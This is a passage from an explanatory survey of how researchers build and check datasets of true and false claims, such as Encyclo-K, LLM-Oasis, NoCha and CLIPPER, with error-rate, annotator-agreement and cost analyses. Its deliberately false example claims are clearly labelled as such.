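### Rewriting by a list of error types

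Textbook statements are longer than single facts and offer more ways to introduce an error. For *Encyclo-K*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) took screenshots from 62 university textbooks in 11 disciplines and had an image-reading model turn each screenshot into a self-contained statement. They discarded statements that relied on a picture, another part of the book or a vague phrase such as "our country", which left 21,525. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, then wrote a false version of each.

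The prompt has the model act as a senior professor setting a difficult exam, identify the statement's core concepts, choose a kind of error, write the false version and explain what is wrong with it. Liang and colleagues list six kinds of error. The table applies them to the Tolver text, except for one example about poverty. The edits in the last column follow the same instructions but leave the claim true, or at least open to argument.

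| Error type | Edit that makes the claim false | Edit that may not |
|---|---|---|
| Concept substitution | The council voted to buy an old building on Mill Street. | Pring was a retired headteacher. (The text has "schoolteacher", and she may have been both.) |
| Causal inversion | The council refused to buy the novels because Pring had resigned. | Poor health causes poverty. (The original has poverty causing poor health, and both can be true.) |
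| Detail falsification | A leaking roof ruined the books in 1915. | Pring ran the library for eight years. (Strictly true of anyone who ran it for nine.) |
| Temporal dislocation | The library moved before the council voted for a new building. | The library moved after the leak. (The original has "after the vote".) |
| Logical paradox | The leak ruined a third of the books, so only a third survived. | Pring was retired, so she worked without pay. (Only "so" is in doubt.) |
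| Scope modification | The leak ruined all of the books. | The leak ruined some of the books. |

Narrowing a claim's scope is especially risky, because a weaker version of a true claim is also true. Telling a model to introduce a particular type of error therefore doesn't guarantee a false claim, and someone still has to compare the result with the original.

In a successful example from the dataset, the original statement solves the equation *Ax* = *b*, where *A* is a matrix, by multiplying both sides by the inverse matrix *A*⁻¹ to get *x* = *A*⁻¹*b*. DeepSeek-R1's version multiplies only the left side and concludes that *x* = *b*. The algebra looks orderly, but a reader who follows each step can find the error.

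Three annotators reviewed all the correct statements and found no significant problems. After removing very short rewrites, Liang and colleagues had 21,494 false statements. They reviewed a random sample of 200 and judged all of them to be false, but in five cases the model's explanation of the error was wrong. Wrong explanations don't matter for a true-or-false test, but researchers who need to know where the flaw is, as Recchia and colleagues did, would have a 2.5% error rate in that part of the label.

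Whether the review could have found a wrong label depends on how well the reviewers knew the subject. Liang and colleagues present it as an advantage that their annotators check only the format and need no subject knowledge. A layperson can see that two versions of a graduate-level statement differ, but may not know whether the change makes the statement false. For example, if a rewrite replaced a technical term with a synonym, a layperson could easily mistake the synonym for an error.

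A small share of wrong labels can affect a much larger share of questions, because each question in the benchmark contains eight to ten statements and asks which combination is correct. If 1% of statements had the wrong label, about 9% of nine-statement questions would contain at least one. Finding no wrong labels among 200 statements doesn't rule out a rate of 1%.

When the researchers tested DeepSeek-R1 on single statements, it judged only 69% correctly, although it had written all the false ones. It had written each false statement from a correct one, which it did not have during the test. Missing knowledge, as well as subtle errors or bad labels, may therefore explain a capable model's low score.

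### Falsifying one claim and rewriting the passage

To build LLM-Oasis, a collection of 81,275 pairs of true and false paragraphs, Scirè, Bejgu and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Mirage?*, took each passage apart before changing anything. They chose a random five-sentence passage from each of the most visited English Wikipedia pages and gave it to GPT-4 with a single prompt that asked for four steps:

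1. Extract every claim in the passage as a short sentence that makes sense alone.
2. Alter the most relevant claim to make it subtly false, without changing a date, number or name and without simply adding "not".
3. Write an accurate paraphrase of the passage from the extracted claims.
4. Write a false version that matches the paraphrase except for the altered claim.

GPT-4 extracted five claims from one passage about the Amazon rainforest, including that Brazil contains 60% of the forest, and changed that claim to "The majority of the forest is contained within Peru." Both finished paragraphs describe a damp broadleaf forest that spans nine countries, and they differ only at the end.

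The new claim is certainly false, but GPT-4 created it by replacing Brazil with Peru, even though the prompt prohibits changing the names of places. The accurate paraphrase also differs slightly from its source: the forest covers "most" of the Amazon basin in Wikipedia's text, but "a significant portion" in the paraphrase. This change is harmless because it weakens the claim. The reverse change could put an unintended error in a paragraph labeled "true".

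Five linguists checked a sample of 1,750 items at each stage. The table gives the share they judged correct.

| Stage | Question for the linguists | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting claims | Does each claim match the passage, and is it a single fact? | 96.78% |
| Falsifying one claim | Does the altered claim contradict the original? | 98.55% |
| Accurate paragraph | Does it express each claim correctly, in new words? | 90.36% |
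| False paragraph | Does it express each claim, including the altered one? | 89.20% |

About 1.5% of the sampled alterations did not contradict the original claim, often because GPT-4 had changed only one word. It replaced "authored" with "wrote" in a claim about a journalist's article, and "milder" with "warmer" in a comparison of winter weather in Washington and New York. If the sample is representative, about 1,200 of the 81,275 altered claims have this problem, and the paragraphs built on them are labeled "false" but contain no planted error.

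Extraction mistakes affect the "true" label. One passage described what would follow *if* interest rates were the main motive for international investment. GPT-4 dropped the "if" and extracted the claim that interest rates motivate international investment. A paraphrase of that claim would be labeled "true" while asserting something the passage presents only as a hypothetical. If the 3.2% error rate applies to single claims, as many as a quarter of the passages could contain an extraction error, since each has about 8.4 claims. Some of those errors would be harmless, because the linguists also counted claims that combined more than one fact as errors.

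The linguists often found omissions at the last two stages. One paragraph, for example, gave the year Boris Yeltsin formed the Russian armed forces but not the month. Scirè and colleagues report that none of these omissions changed whether a paragraph was true or false, so the 10% error rates at those stages shouldn't be read as rates of label error.

The linguists started from a list of claims and looked for each one in the paragraph, so they had no reason to examine any detail that GPT-4 might have added. An invented detail would make an accurate paragraph false, or add a second error to a false one, without lowering any of the four percentages.

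Scirè and colleagues' test set contains only items that no linguist faulted at any stage, about 2,000 in all. They recommend using the unchecked remainder to develop systems rather than to compare them. They also considered using a separate prompt for each step, which would have cost about four times as much, but they found no substantial improvement in quality in an informal comparison during development.

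### Building claims from a graph of the document

A claim about a long document tests reading better when its parts come from different places in the document. *SynClaimEval* (Elaraby and Maheswari, 2025) used graphs to produce such claims. GPT-4o first summarized each document in at most 1,000 words, a step borrowed from earlier work on claims about books, and then extracted triples from the summary. For one government report, the triples were that a US senator's office account *has as a category* staff pay, and that staff pay *accounts for* 90% of spending. Triples that share an item form a graph, and each claim draws on a path of up to three links. From the path in this example, GPT-4o wrote that staff pay makes up about 90% of the account's spending and is its largest category.

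GPT-4o made a claim false by either corrupting a link on the path or adding one that the document did not contain. A second type of graph connected assertions with the reasons for and against them. With this graph, GPT-4o could make a claim false by treating an objection as support. For comparison, the researchers also had GPT-4o write claims from the summary without a graph.

They defined four types of error. A *negation* error reverses a claim, as in "Pring did not resign." An *entity-relation* error swaps people, things or actions, as in "The council resigned after Pring refused to buy the novels." A *discourse* error corrupts the reasoning, for instance by swapping cause and effect. These three types should contradict the source. An *unverifiable* claim, which the dataset also counts as false, adds a plausible but unsupported detail, such as "Pring had taught in Tolver for thirty years."

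To compare the types, Elaraby and Maheswari trained two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on two versions of the data. One contained only unverifiable false claims, and the other contained equal numbers of unverifiable and contradictory ones. The mixture generally gave better results on three test sets, with one exception for Qwen. One would expect this, since training only on invented additions gives a model no examples of distorted facts. It was less clear whether the training itself helped, because Qwen scored lower than before on two of the three test sets after training on claims from any one of the three methods.

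The published human check covers the easiest part of the collection. Three annotators compared 540 claims and their labels with the source and agreed with 97% to 99% of the labels, depending on the type of claim. All 540 came from the set written without a graph, from documents cut to about 4,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads). Claims in that set average 23 words, compared with 32 for claims from the graph of facts and 45 for claims from the graph of arguments. The check did not measure the error rate of these longer claims, which usually have more parts that can be wrong.

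The check also didn't cover the summaries separately. If GPT-4o misreported a document in its summary, it could build an entire graph on the mistake and write "true" claims that the document doesn't support.

GPT-4o also judged claims from the set that the annotators had sampled. Averaged over four types of document, it agreed with the intended label for 98% of negations but only about 82% of entity-relation and discourse errors. Its agreement across the three types was about 87%, compared with 99% for the human annotators. Either GPT-4o missed many real errors, including ones it had written itself, or the annotators accepted claims that were not clearly false. The annotators' task may have encouraged this, because confirming an existing label is easier than choosing one. Deciding between these explanations would require a careful rereading of the claims on which GPT-4o and the annotators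 differ.

### Putting true events in a false order

All of these procedures put something false in the text. Zheng and colleagues wanted false stories made entirely of true events, like the one about Mike and Amy, and built a dataset of them called MontageLie. They started with existing summaries of television episodes and works of literature, which they treated as accurate. GPT-4o mini broke each summary into a list of events in the order in which they happened, and a program shuffled the list by a controlled amount:

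degree of shuffling = pairs of events in the wrong order ÷ all pairs of events

The false version of Mike and Amy's story moves the last of its three events, the outing with John, to the front. This puts two of the three pairs of events in the wrong order, so the degree of shuffling is about 0.67. The researchers made four versions of each story. The easiest to detect had a degree of 0.80 to 0.90, and the hardest had 0.05 to 0.15. A story with ten events has 45 pairs, so its hardest version has three to six pairs in the wrong order.

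GPT-4o mini often failed to keep the shuffled order when it received all the events at once, so the researchers gave it one event at a time and told it that each new event happened after the previous ones. They also had it retell every version with a different narrative technique, such as a flashback, to test whether checking methods mistake a change in the telling for a change in the story. The full dataset has 1,303 source texts, each with two texts labeled "true" (the summary and its retelling) and eight labeled "false".

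If two events happened at the same time, or the source doesn't fix their order, swapping them leaves the story true and makes its "false" label wrong. This is most likely in the hardest versions, which swap only a few pairs. The prompt also told the model to avoid phrases such as "next", so a finished text may only imply the false order, by listing events in a sequence that most readers will take to be chronological. But the dataset also contains accurate flashbacks, which tell events out of order, and a careful reader could sometimes take a supposed lie for one of these.

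Two people, one of them an author of the paper, checked 200 false versions and 200 retellings. All the false versions in the two easier groups differed in meaning from the original summary, as did 98% in the third group and 96% in the hardest. This decline is expected, but each group contained only 50 texts, so it reflects one failure in the third group and two in the hardest.

The check was also easier than verifying the label. The checkers asked whether the meaning had changed from the *summary*, but a story can differ in meaning from the summary without contradicting the source text. Comparing the story with the summary also cannot detect an error already in the original summary.

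### What the samples could and could not find

For each check done by people, the table below gives the number of supposedly false items they read, the number they found not to be false, and the highest error rate compatible with the result. These rates are one-sided 95% confidence limits and assume that the items were sampled at random and the readers made no mistakes.

| Builders | False items read | Not false | Rate could be as high as | What the readers judged |
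|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kadotani and colleagues | 100 | 1 | 4.7% | Whether the sentence is false |
| Liang and colleagues | 200 | 0 | 1.5% | Whether the statement is false, and why |
| Scirè and colleagues | 1,750 | about 25 | 2.0% | Whether the altered claim contradicts the original claim |
| Elaraby and Maheswari | 180 (contradictory only) | 1 or 2 | 3.5% | Whether the label fits the source |
| Zheng and colleagues | 200 | 3 | 3.8% | Whether the meaning differs from the summary |

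These low rates suggest that a capable model usually succeeds when it is asked to make a claim false. They can't be used to rank the procedures, because the readers answered different questions. LLM-Oasis has the largest sample, but its readers compared one short claim with another and didn't have to search a document. In Zheng and colleagues' hardest group alone, there were two failures in 50, which puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 12%.

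A low rate is also little evidence about errors the question didn't cover. A builder can report 98.55% for the planted error and still miss an unplanned one elsewhere in the paragraph. None of the questions in the table covers whether the claim is ambiguous, whether judging it takes outside knowledge, or whether the wording of the false version gives it away. None of the samples was meant to measure the whole process from the source text to the final label.

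### Marking the false words

One remedy is to have people mark everything in a text that departs from its source, instead of only confirming a single planted error. *MisSpans* (Liu, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) did this for 280 fake news stories containing 1,749 sentences. People, not language models, wrote the stories. Crowd workers wrote 240 of them by imitating real reports, and the other 40 had circulated on the web. Each was paired with a real story on the same subject.

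Two language experts compared every fake sentence with the real story, without using outside knowledge, and marked the shortest run of words that carried each piece of misinformation. They gave each marked passage a type and a short explanation. "Inconsistency" means the real story has a different detail, and "no mention" means nothing in the real story corresponds to the passage. In the Tolver paragraph, they would mark the word "two" in "two years later" as an inconsistency.

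Unlike a single verdict, these labels show how much of a paragraph is wrong and distinguish contradicted claims from unsupported ones. They also mark each error separately, so the first doesn't obscure the second.

The drawback is that annotators can disagree about how to mark the same change. On 30 randomly chosen stories, the experts' agreement was 0.70 out of 1 when their marks had to match exactly, and 0.85 when the marks only had to overlap. These figures describe agreement after Liu and colleagues had settled one recurring dispute. Suppose the library moves to Mill Street in 1919 in the real story but burns down in 1915 in the fake one. One annotator might mark the whole fire as an invented event, while another might mark the action and the date as two altered details. Both choices are reasonable. In such cases, the researchers used the separate, shorter marks.

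Some marks also depend on a judgment about tone. One fake story calls the "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory a controversy, where the real story calls it a hoax. Liu and colleagues count this as a difference a model should find, although the change softens the description more than it makes it false.

They tested 15 language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025. The best score was 0.30 for exact matches and only 0.43 when overlaps were allowed. Many failures came from sentences with several separate errors, where the models found some and missed others. The models also tended to mark a whole phrase where the experts had marked a single noun or verb.

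Marking words works less well for the lies that Zheng and colleagues constructed. In "Pring resigned, and the council then refused to buy the novels", an annotator can mark "then". But if the text gives the two events in separate sentences, in the wrong order, every word is accurate and the annotator has nothing to mark.

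## Claims about whole books: human writers and model writers

Claims about a whole novel are harder to check than one-word edits, where a reviewer can compare the original sentence with the altered one. To judge a claim that connects an event in chapter 3 with another in chapter 30, a person has to have read the book, which takes at least eight hours, and remember it. NoCha and CLIPPER both consist of paired true and false claims about whole books. People wrote most of the claims in NoCha, and a language model wrote those in CLIPPER, so comparing the two gives some idea of how replacing paid readers with a model affects the labels.

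### Readers who wrote about novels they knew

Karpinska and colleagues recruited 23 people, 18 of them freelancers, who said they had read novels published in 2023 or 2024, and had them write about those novels rather than assigning books. The 1,001 pairs cover 67 books with an average length of about 98,500 words. Four of the books are classics, and the rest are recent, which makes it harder for a model to answer from memory.

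Under the guidelines, each false claim had to contain some truth, and every claim was to be about one sentence long and possible to judge from the book alone, even if the book belonged to a series. The true claim had to be "indisputably true" and rule out its false counterpart. Each writer also added a short note explaining why the claims were true or false.

NoCha's website gives an example from the fantasy novel *The Tainted Cup*. In the true claim, a character called Nusis can't work out what type of portal a certain key opens, and in the false claim she can. According to the writer's note, she fails because the "key" is actually the cure for a poisoning. The note makes the label much easier to check, because a reviewer only has to confirm what the object is. But if the object isn't a key, it opens no portal, so even the true claim rests on a false assumption. Most readers would still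 accept the true claim, but a strict verifier might reject both.

About 30% of the pairs in NoCha contain one claim that came from a language model. Karpinska and colleagues trained their writers by giving them a model's false claim and asking for a true counterpart, and they kept the pairs that passed review.

Two of the researchers checked every claim at least three times and went back to the writer when anything was unclear. This took each of them about 160 hours, and their combined time came to nearly ten minutes per claim. They also found that writers struggled to think of challenging pairs after the first 10 to 15 for a book.

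### What the second readers disputed

New readers rechecked 152 of NoCha's claims and agreed with 148 of the labels. They received almost the same instructions as the models and had to reach their own verdicts.

The label error rate of 2.6% calculated earlier treats all four disagreements as label errors, but two of them, which form one pair, were the new reader's mistake. That pair was about whether a couple had been engaged for two years or three. They had been together for three years but engaged for two, a detail the book mentions only once. The other disputed pair was about *The Great Gatsby*, and the original writer had confused the book with a film of it. One bad pair in 76 is an error rate of 1.3%, with a 95% interval from almost zero to about 7%. However, the published counts are not quite consistent. Karpinska and colleagues describe two disputed pairs but also report agreement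 on 72 of 76, which would mean four.

The *Gatsby* mistake shows that human writers can also bring in outside knowledge without noticing. The recent novels in the validation sample had no film versions to cause the same confusion, and the researchers rechecked all the claims about classics. They publish only those claims, withholding the rest for copyright reasons and to keep it out of models' training data, so outsiders can't repeat the check on most of the dataset.

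Some labels also depend on interpretation. A claim about Nora Roberts's *Inheritance*, labeled "true", describes a ghost called Clover as benevolent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected it because the book never states this outright. The researchers agreed that it doesn't, but counted the rejection as an error because Clover comforts the heroine and tries to protect her. Their reading is sensible, but "benevolent" is a judgment of character that a reader could reasonably dispute, so the claim fits poorly with the rule that true claims must be indisputable.

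Another claim, also labeled "true", is hard for a different reason. It says that Emily Sparrow, who disappears in 1966 in *How to Solve Your Own Murder*, was pregnant with John's child. Gemini 1.5 Pro rejected it on the grounds that the book hints at two possible fathers. The 1966 chapters do leave the question open, but in the present-day story John tells Emily's granddaughter that he is her grandfather. The model failed to use this evidence, which settles the question.

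### The scores of 2024 and what came after

GPT-4o did best of the models that Karpinska and colleagues tested in 2024, with 55.8% of pairs correct. Claude 3 Opus scored 49.4% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 48.1%. Guessing would score 25%. The models did not all judge the same pairs, because each received only the books short enough for it and the two Gemini models refused to process nearly half of the claims. On the 354 pairs that all six commercial models judged, GPT-4o still led, with 58.2%.

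The models did worst when the evidence was spread through a book. Readers classified 121 pairs by how much text a person would need to judge them, and nearly half needed the whole book. The commercial models averaged 59.8% on pairs that needed only one or two sentences, 47.6% on those that needed a longer passage, and 41.6% on those that needed the whole book.

The models sometimes gave wrong reasons for correct verdicts. Three of the researchers read the models' explanations for seven books they knew, and found mistakes in 22% of the explanations that accompanied GPT-4o's correct verdicts and 66% of those that accompanied Gemini 1.5 Flash's. Pairing the claims filters out some lucky answers, but these errors were in explanations for single claims, and a model can also judge both claims in a pair correctly for bad reasons.

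These scores are out of date. OpenAI's o1-preview had taken the lead with 67.4% by the time Pham and colleagues described CLIPPER in 2025. NoCha's *A Novel Challenge for long-context language models* also records that the benchmark gained 164 pairs from 13 more books in November 2024.

Models improved faster on a related test. OpenAI's later model o3 answered every question correctly on stories of roughly 96,000 words, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 achieves near-perfect performance on long context benchmark*. Epoch AI explains that the test has only 36 questions about 30 stories, so a model with a real accuracy as low as 92% could still get a perfect score. The result can't be converted into a NoCha score, but the 2024 figure of 55.8% is clearly a poor guide to how well current models understand a novel.

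Label errors can explain very little of the models' shortfall in 2024. If 1.3% of NoCha's pairs are mislabeled, a perfect reader would still score nearly 99%.

### Writing claims from an outline

Pham and colleagues wanted thousands of such claims for training, far more than they could afford to buy from readers. They faced an awkward problem. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model they used to write claims, had scored only about 40% on NoCha, so they could hardly trust it to check claims against a full novel. Their solution was to shorten the book first. They collected 479 out-of-copyright works of fiction, averaging about 90,000 tokens, and put each through five steps:

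1. GPT-4o summarizes the whole book in a few paragraphs.
2. Claude outlines each chapter, with a one-sentence synopsis, a list of up to seven main events and a list of characters. The outlines together are about a tenth as long as the book.
3. Claude writes pairs of claims from the outlines and the summary. Some pairs combine events from at least two chapters, and others stay within one. Each claim comes with an explanation that cites chapters.
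4. Claude finds claims that repeat one another, and the duplicates are dropped.
5. GPT-4o compares the remaining claims with the outline and rejects those it finds invalid.

The researchers used GPT-4o for the last step because a model may be biased towards text it wrote. Deduplication removed 59.4% of the original claims and the final check removed 2.4%. About 19,000 claims remained.

To make a false claim, Claude was supposed to change only one aspect of the true one and keep the length and sentence structure similar. It often changed more. In one true claim, an alien building contains a jelly-like bed and a control panel for communicating with other ships. The false version has a metal bed and a control panel for time travel. A poster by Pham and colleagues shows a pair about *The Picture of Dorian Gray* with three changes. In the true claim, Lord Henry praises the portrait and suggests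 exhibiting it, but the painter refuses for personal reasons. In the false one, Lord Henry criticizes the portrait and suggests destroying it, and the painter refuses because of its monetary value.

Extra changes make a "false" label more likely to be right, since the claim is false if any one of them is. They also give a verifier more chances to notice something wrong, which may be one reason why CLIPPER's claims are easier than NoCha's. Training on CLIPPER raised the share of pairs that the small model Llama 3.1 8B got right from 27.9% to 76.0% on CLIPPER's own test set, but only from 16.5% to 32.2% on NoCha. Pham and colleagues offer another explanation: human readers ask about small details that an outline leaves out.

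### Which flaws the outlines removed

To test whether the outlines helped, Pham and colleagues also had Claude write pairs directly from the full text of each book. They inspected 52 of these claims and 66 from CLIPPER, all about the same six novels. Only 26.9% of the claims written from the full text had no flaws, compared with 83.3% of CLIPPER's. The table breaks down these results, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

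| Result of inspection | Direct from the book (52) | CLIPPER (66) | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid: the claim is wrong about the book, or the pair doesn't work | 6 (11.5%) | 6 (9.1%) | −2.4 |
| Valid, but the explanation cites the wrong chapters | 15 (28.9%) | 3 (4.6%) | −24.3 |
| Duplicates another claim | 9 (17.3%) | 2 (3.0%) | −14.3 |
| Gives away where to look, by a quotation or chapter number | 8 (15.4%) | 0 (0.0%) | −15.4 |
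| No flaw | 14 (26.9%) | 55 (83.3%) | +56.4 |

Only the first row is about whether the labels are right. A wrong chapter citation leaves the verdict correct, but it matters to anyone who trains a model on the explanations, as Pham and colleagues did. One explanation of a claim about *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* cites four chapters but leaves out the one that reveals where a character is hiding. Duplicates add little to a dataset, and chapter numbers make a claim too easy to verify because they show where to look.

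Almost all of the improvement therefore came from reducing flaws that don't affect the label. Each sample contained six invalid claims. The 95% intervals for the rates of invalid claims are about 5% to 23% for the direct method and 4% to 18% for CLIPPER. The difference could be anything from 14 points in CLIPPER's favor to 9 points against it. If the true rates were exactly 11.5% and 9.1%, researchers would need about 2,400 claims from each method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This comparison is far too small to show whether writing from outlines improves the labels.

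If 9.1% of claims were invalid, between 9% and 18% of pairs could contain an invalid claim, depending on how those claims were paired. A perfect system would then score between 82% and 91% on the test, so the trained model's 76.0% may be closer to the highest achievable score than it looks.

The six novels were also better known than much of the collection. Pham and colleagues chose them because the annotator already knew them, and they include *Frankenstein*, *Alice in Wonderland* and *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*. Language models have probably seen a lot of writing about these books, which could help the models outline them accurately. Outlines of the more obscure books may be less accurate.

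One CLIPPER claim about an obscure book, John Esten Cooke's *The Youth of Jefferson*, is that a character called Jacques "consistently uses pastoral themes" to express his love. The claim is labeled "true", and the supporting explanation cites two conversations, in chapters 2 and 17. Two conversations can't establish that he does this consistently, and a list of main events is unlikely to show how he talks in the chapters between. Llama 3.1 8B's response to the claim raised this doubt before the model was trained on CLIPPER. After training, its response accepted the claim without raising the doubt.

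### The proposals that Anne refused

The direct method produced the "not entirely false" claim mentioned earlier, that Anne rejects three proposals at Redmond College because she doesn't love the men. One of the three is Gilbert Blythe, whom she later agrees to marry. The claim is right about Gilbert if "doesn't love" describes what Anne believes when she refuses him, and wrong if it describes what she really feels. Even a reader who knows the novel perfectly could defend either verdict.

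If Claude had changed the name of the college, anyone with the book could have checked the claim in a minute. Changing a motive produces a subtler claim, which a verifier can't check by looking up a single sentence. But novelists often leave motives open, so the edits that produce the hardest claims are also the most likely to produce unreliable labels.

CLIPPER's prompts offer some protection against this by telling Claude to leave interpretation out of both the outlines and the claims. But the prompt for the direct method also forbids interpretation in the claims, and that method still produced the claim about Anne. Pham and colleagues print flawed claims only from the direct method, so it is unclear whether CLIPPER's six invalid claims had the same problem.

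### Why the filter missed invalid claims

The GPT-4o filter in the CLIPPER pipeline rejected 2.4% of claims as invalid. Human inspection of 66 claims found that 9.1% were invalid. The 9.1% appears to be the share of invalid claims that remained after filtering, because Pham and colleagues describe the 66 claims as output of the pipeline, which includes the filter, but they never state directly that these claims had passed it.

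If both removal rates are percentages of the original claims, deduplication had already removed 59.4% of them, and the filter rejected about 6% of the rest, a larger share than its stated rate suggests. The filter therefore had some effect, but invalid claims could still get past it in at least two ways.

First, GPT-4o compared each claim with the outline, while the human annotator compared it with the book. As with the summaries behind SynClaimEval, a mistake in an outline could become a "true" claim, and the filter would pass it because the outline supported it. An omission could also make a "false" claim true. Suppose the alien building with the jelly-like bed also had a metal bed in another room, and the outline didn't mention it. The metal bed in the false version would then be correct, and nobody could discover this from the outline.

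Second, under the filter's instructions, GPT-4o splits a claim into parts and checks that the outline supports each part and the connection between them. One worked example rejects the claim that Jenny cooks breakfast for Mo *because* he feels hungry and sad, since the outline gives no such cause. This is a good test for true claims, but a correctly labeled false claim should fail it, and the printed instructions contain no step for confirming that the false claim in a pair is false. The filter seems to lack a check that builders need, because claims meant to be false that turned out to be valid were a common problem in the direct method.

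Pham and colleagues tested the filter by reviewing 72 pairs by hand. They disagreed with GPT-4o only once, over a claim it had accepted and they found too subjective. That is a much lower rate than six invalid claims in 66, or 9.1%. At 9.1%, a review of 72 items should find six or seven invalid ones, and the chance of finding no more than one is below 1%. Luck could explain part of the gap, because the 9.1% is itself uncertain. But the main reason is probably that a reviewer who checks whether GPT-4o applied the outline correctly will miss errors in the outline itself.

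A related test is another reason to be cautious about GPT-4o. The researchers judged whether the explanations for the same 66 claims were properly grounded, and compared their answers with those of three models. A version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's output gave a different answer once, another Llama model three times and GPT-4o ten times. The researchers used the first Llama model, the best of the three, to check a larger set of explanations, again against the outlines, and it rated 98.5% of them as grounded.

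Undetected label errors may also account for some of the trained models' apparent mistakes. On the test claims that span several chapters, a Qwen model trained on CLIPPER rejected 37 claims labeled true and accepted 97 labeled false. Pham and colleagues take this as a sign that false claims are harder, and the NoCha paper had reported the same for some models. But some of the 97 may be true, in which case the model was right to accept them. Finding out how many would require checking the claims against the novels.

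### What a claim costs, and what a check costs

CLIPPER's claims cost about 5 cents each. Claims written directly from the book cost more, at 7 cents each, because Claude has to process a whole novel to write them. Each flawless claim costs about 6 cents with CLIPPER and 26 cents with the direct method. Pham and colleagues put the cost of a human-written claim at $1.70, based on NoCha's total of about $3,330. At that price, CLIPPER's 19,000 claims would have cost about $32,000 instead of a little under $1,000.

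The figure for human writers is too low because it leaves out the 320 hours that two of NoCha's researchers spent on review. At the freelancers' rate of $18 to $30 an hour, that time would add $3 to $5 per claim. The review probably also explains much of NoCha's low error rate. One bad pair in 76 against six invalid claims in 66 is not a fair comparison of human and model writers, because NoCha's claims had far more review and were about different books, and nearly a third of its pairs included a model's work.

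Checking claims can cost more than writing them. Karpinska and colleagues paid writers about $1.40 per claim and second readers $1.88. Having a reader check all of CLIPPER at the second rate would cost about $36,000, more than 36 times what it cost to generate.

Checking a random sample of 300 claims would be much cheaper, at about $560. If 9% of them proved invalid, the range for CLIPPER's error rate would narrow from 4–18% to about 6–13%. The $560 assumes that the checkers have already read the books. For a forgotten nineteenth-century novel, a builder would probably have to pay someone to read it first, which would add at least $144 per book at the same hourly rates.

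## Experiments on claims that need outside knowledge

Outside knowledge, the facts that a verdict needs but the source text lacks, enters a dataset in three ways.

A generating model can add a true detail that is not in the source. In an example from Valjakka and colleagues, the question is which city the River Yarra flows through, and the reference answer is "Melbourne". A language model replied that the river flows through Melbourne, "which is the capital of the Australian state of Victoria". The added detail is correct, but the reference answer does not support it.

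A planted error doesn't always contradict the reference. If someone changed "Victoria" to "New South Wales", the answer would contain a false statement, but a verifier who compared it with the reference would find no contradiction.

The verdict can also depend on a fact that some readers don't know. Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, asked annotators to check summaries of short passages. In a pilot run, many of the sports passages used European terms that the annotators didn't know. If a passage says that a goalkeeper "kept a clean sheet" and the summary says that the other team did not score, the passage supports the summary, but only a reader who knows the expression can tell.

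Whether the Victoria answer is acceptable depends on the criterion. The New South Wales answer is wrong under both criteria, but a verifier with only the reference can conclude only that the detail is unsupported. The label for the clean-sheet summary is correct under both criteria, but a verifier's score on it partly measures knowledge of football.

### The same answers under two criteria

Valjakka and colleagues measured how much labels change depending on whether the criterion is faithfulness, which requires support from the reference, or factual correctness, which does not. They took 300 questions from three public datasets, which cover trivia, questions that require combining several facts, and questions that invite common misconceptions. Three small language models each answered every question, and one annotator labeled all 900 answers for factual correctness.

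A second annotator independently labeled 300 of the answers and agreed with the first on 271, or 90.3%. Raw agreement can look impressive when two people would often agree by luck, so the researchers also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two annotators would match if each gave as many "wrong" verdicts as they actually did, but at random. Here it was about 50%, so kappa is roughly (0.903 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.81. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The annotators agreed least on the questions about misconceptions, where kappa was 0.69.

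Seven LLM judges (language models prompted to assign or check labels) then labeled the same answers. One prompt contained the faithfulness criterion and an instruction not to use outside knowledge. Another contained the factual-correctness criterion and a note that correct information is not an error even if it is missing from the reference. The table shows the agreement, measured by kappa, between the first annotator and two of the strongest judges.

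| Model that wrote the answers | GPT-5.4, faithfulness prompt | GPT-5.4, factual-correctness prompt | Claude Opus 4.7, faithfulness prompt | Claude Opus 4.7, factual-correctness prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.31 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.24 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

The 0.02 comes from GPT-5.4 rejecting almost every answer under the faithfulness prompt. It marked 297 of Mistral's 300 answers wrong, including all 153 that the annotator had marked wrong and 144 of the 147 that were acceptable. The prompt told it to reject details that the reference didn't support, and many of the references are only a name or a short phrase, so nearly any extra detail is unsupported. The 0.02 therefore does not show that GPT-5.4 knew too little to judge the answers.

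Claude Opus 4.7 received the same prompt but raised 84 false alarms on the 499 acceptable answers in the three sets, compared with 381 for GPT-5.4. It seems to have accepted many true additions despite the prompt's instruction to reject them. This would suit a developer who wants labels for factual correctness, but it would be a fault if the labels were meant to measure faithfulness. Valjakka and colleagues collected no human labels under the faithfulness criterion, so we can't tell from their data which judge applied it better.

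The factual-correctness prompt improved agreement for six of the seven judges on all three sets of answers. The exception was Llama 3 8B, which became too lenient and missed 117 of Mistral's 153 wrong answers. Every judge had passed six simple test cases for this prompt, including one with a true addition, so a judge can apply a rule correctly in simple cases and still misapply it to real answers.

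The researchers also tested an older kind of verifier, a model trained only to decide whether one text supports another. It flagged 468 of the 499 acceptable answers. Such a model only compares the answer with the reference, so it cannot distinguish a true addition from a false one.

### Separating the criterion from the prompt's length

The factual-correctness prompt was also longer and more structured, with numbered rules and a series of yes-or-no questions, so the improvement might have come from clearer instructions rather than the change of criterion. To test this, Valjakka and colleagues wrote a structured version of the faithfulness prompt and a short version of the factual-correctness prompt, and ran all four prompts with GPT-5-mini on the 900 answers. The table gives the kappa for each.

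| Criterion | Short prompt | Structured prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Factual correctness | 0.71 | 0.74 |

Changing the criterion from faithfulness to factual correctness raised kappa by about 0.3 with the short prompts and 0.4 with the structured ones. Adding structure made almost no difference under factual correctness. Under faithfulness, which was the wrong criterion for these labels, the clearer instructions in the structured prompts lowered agreement by increasing the judge's false alarms from 266 to 317.

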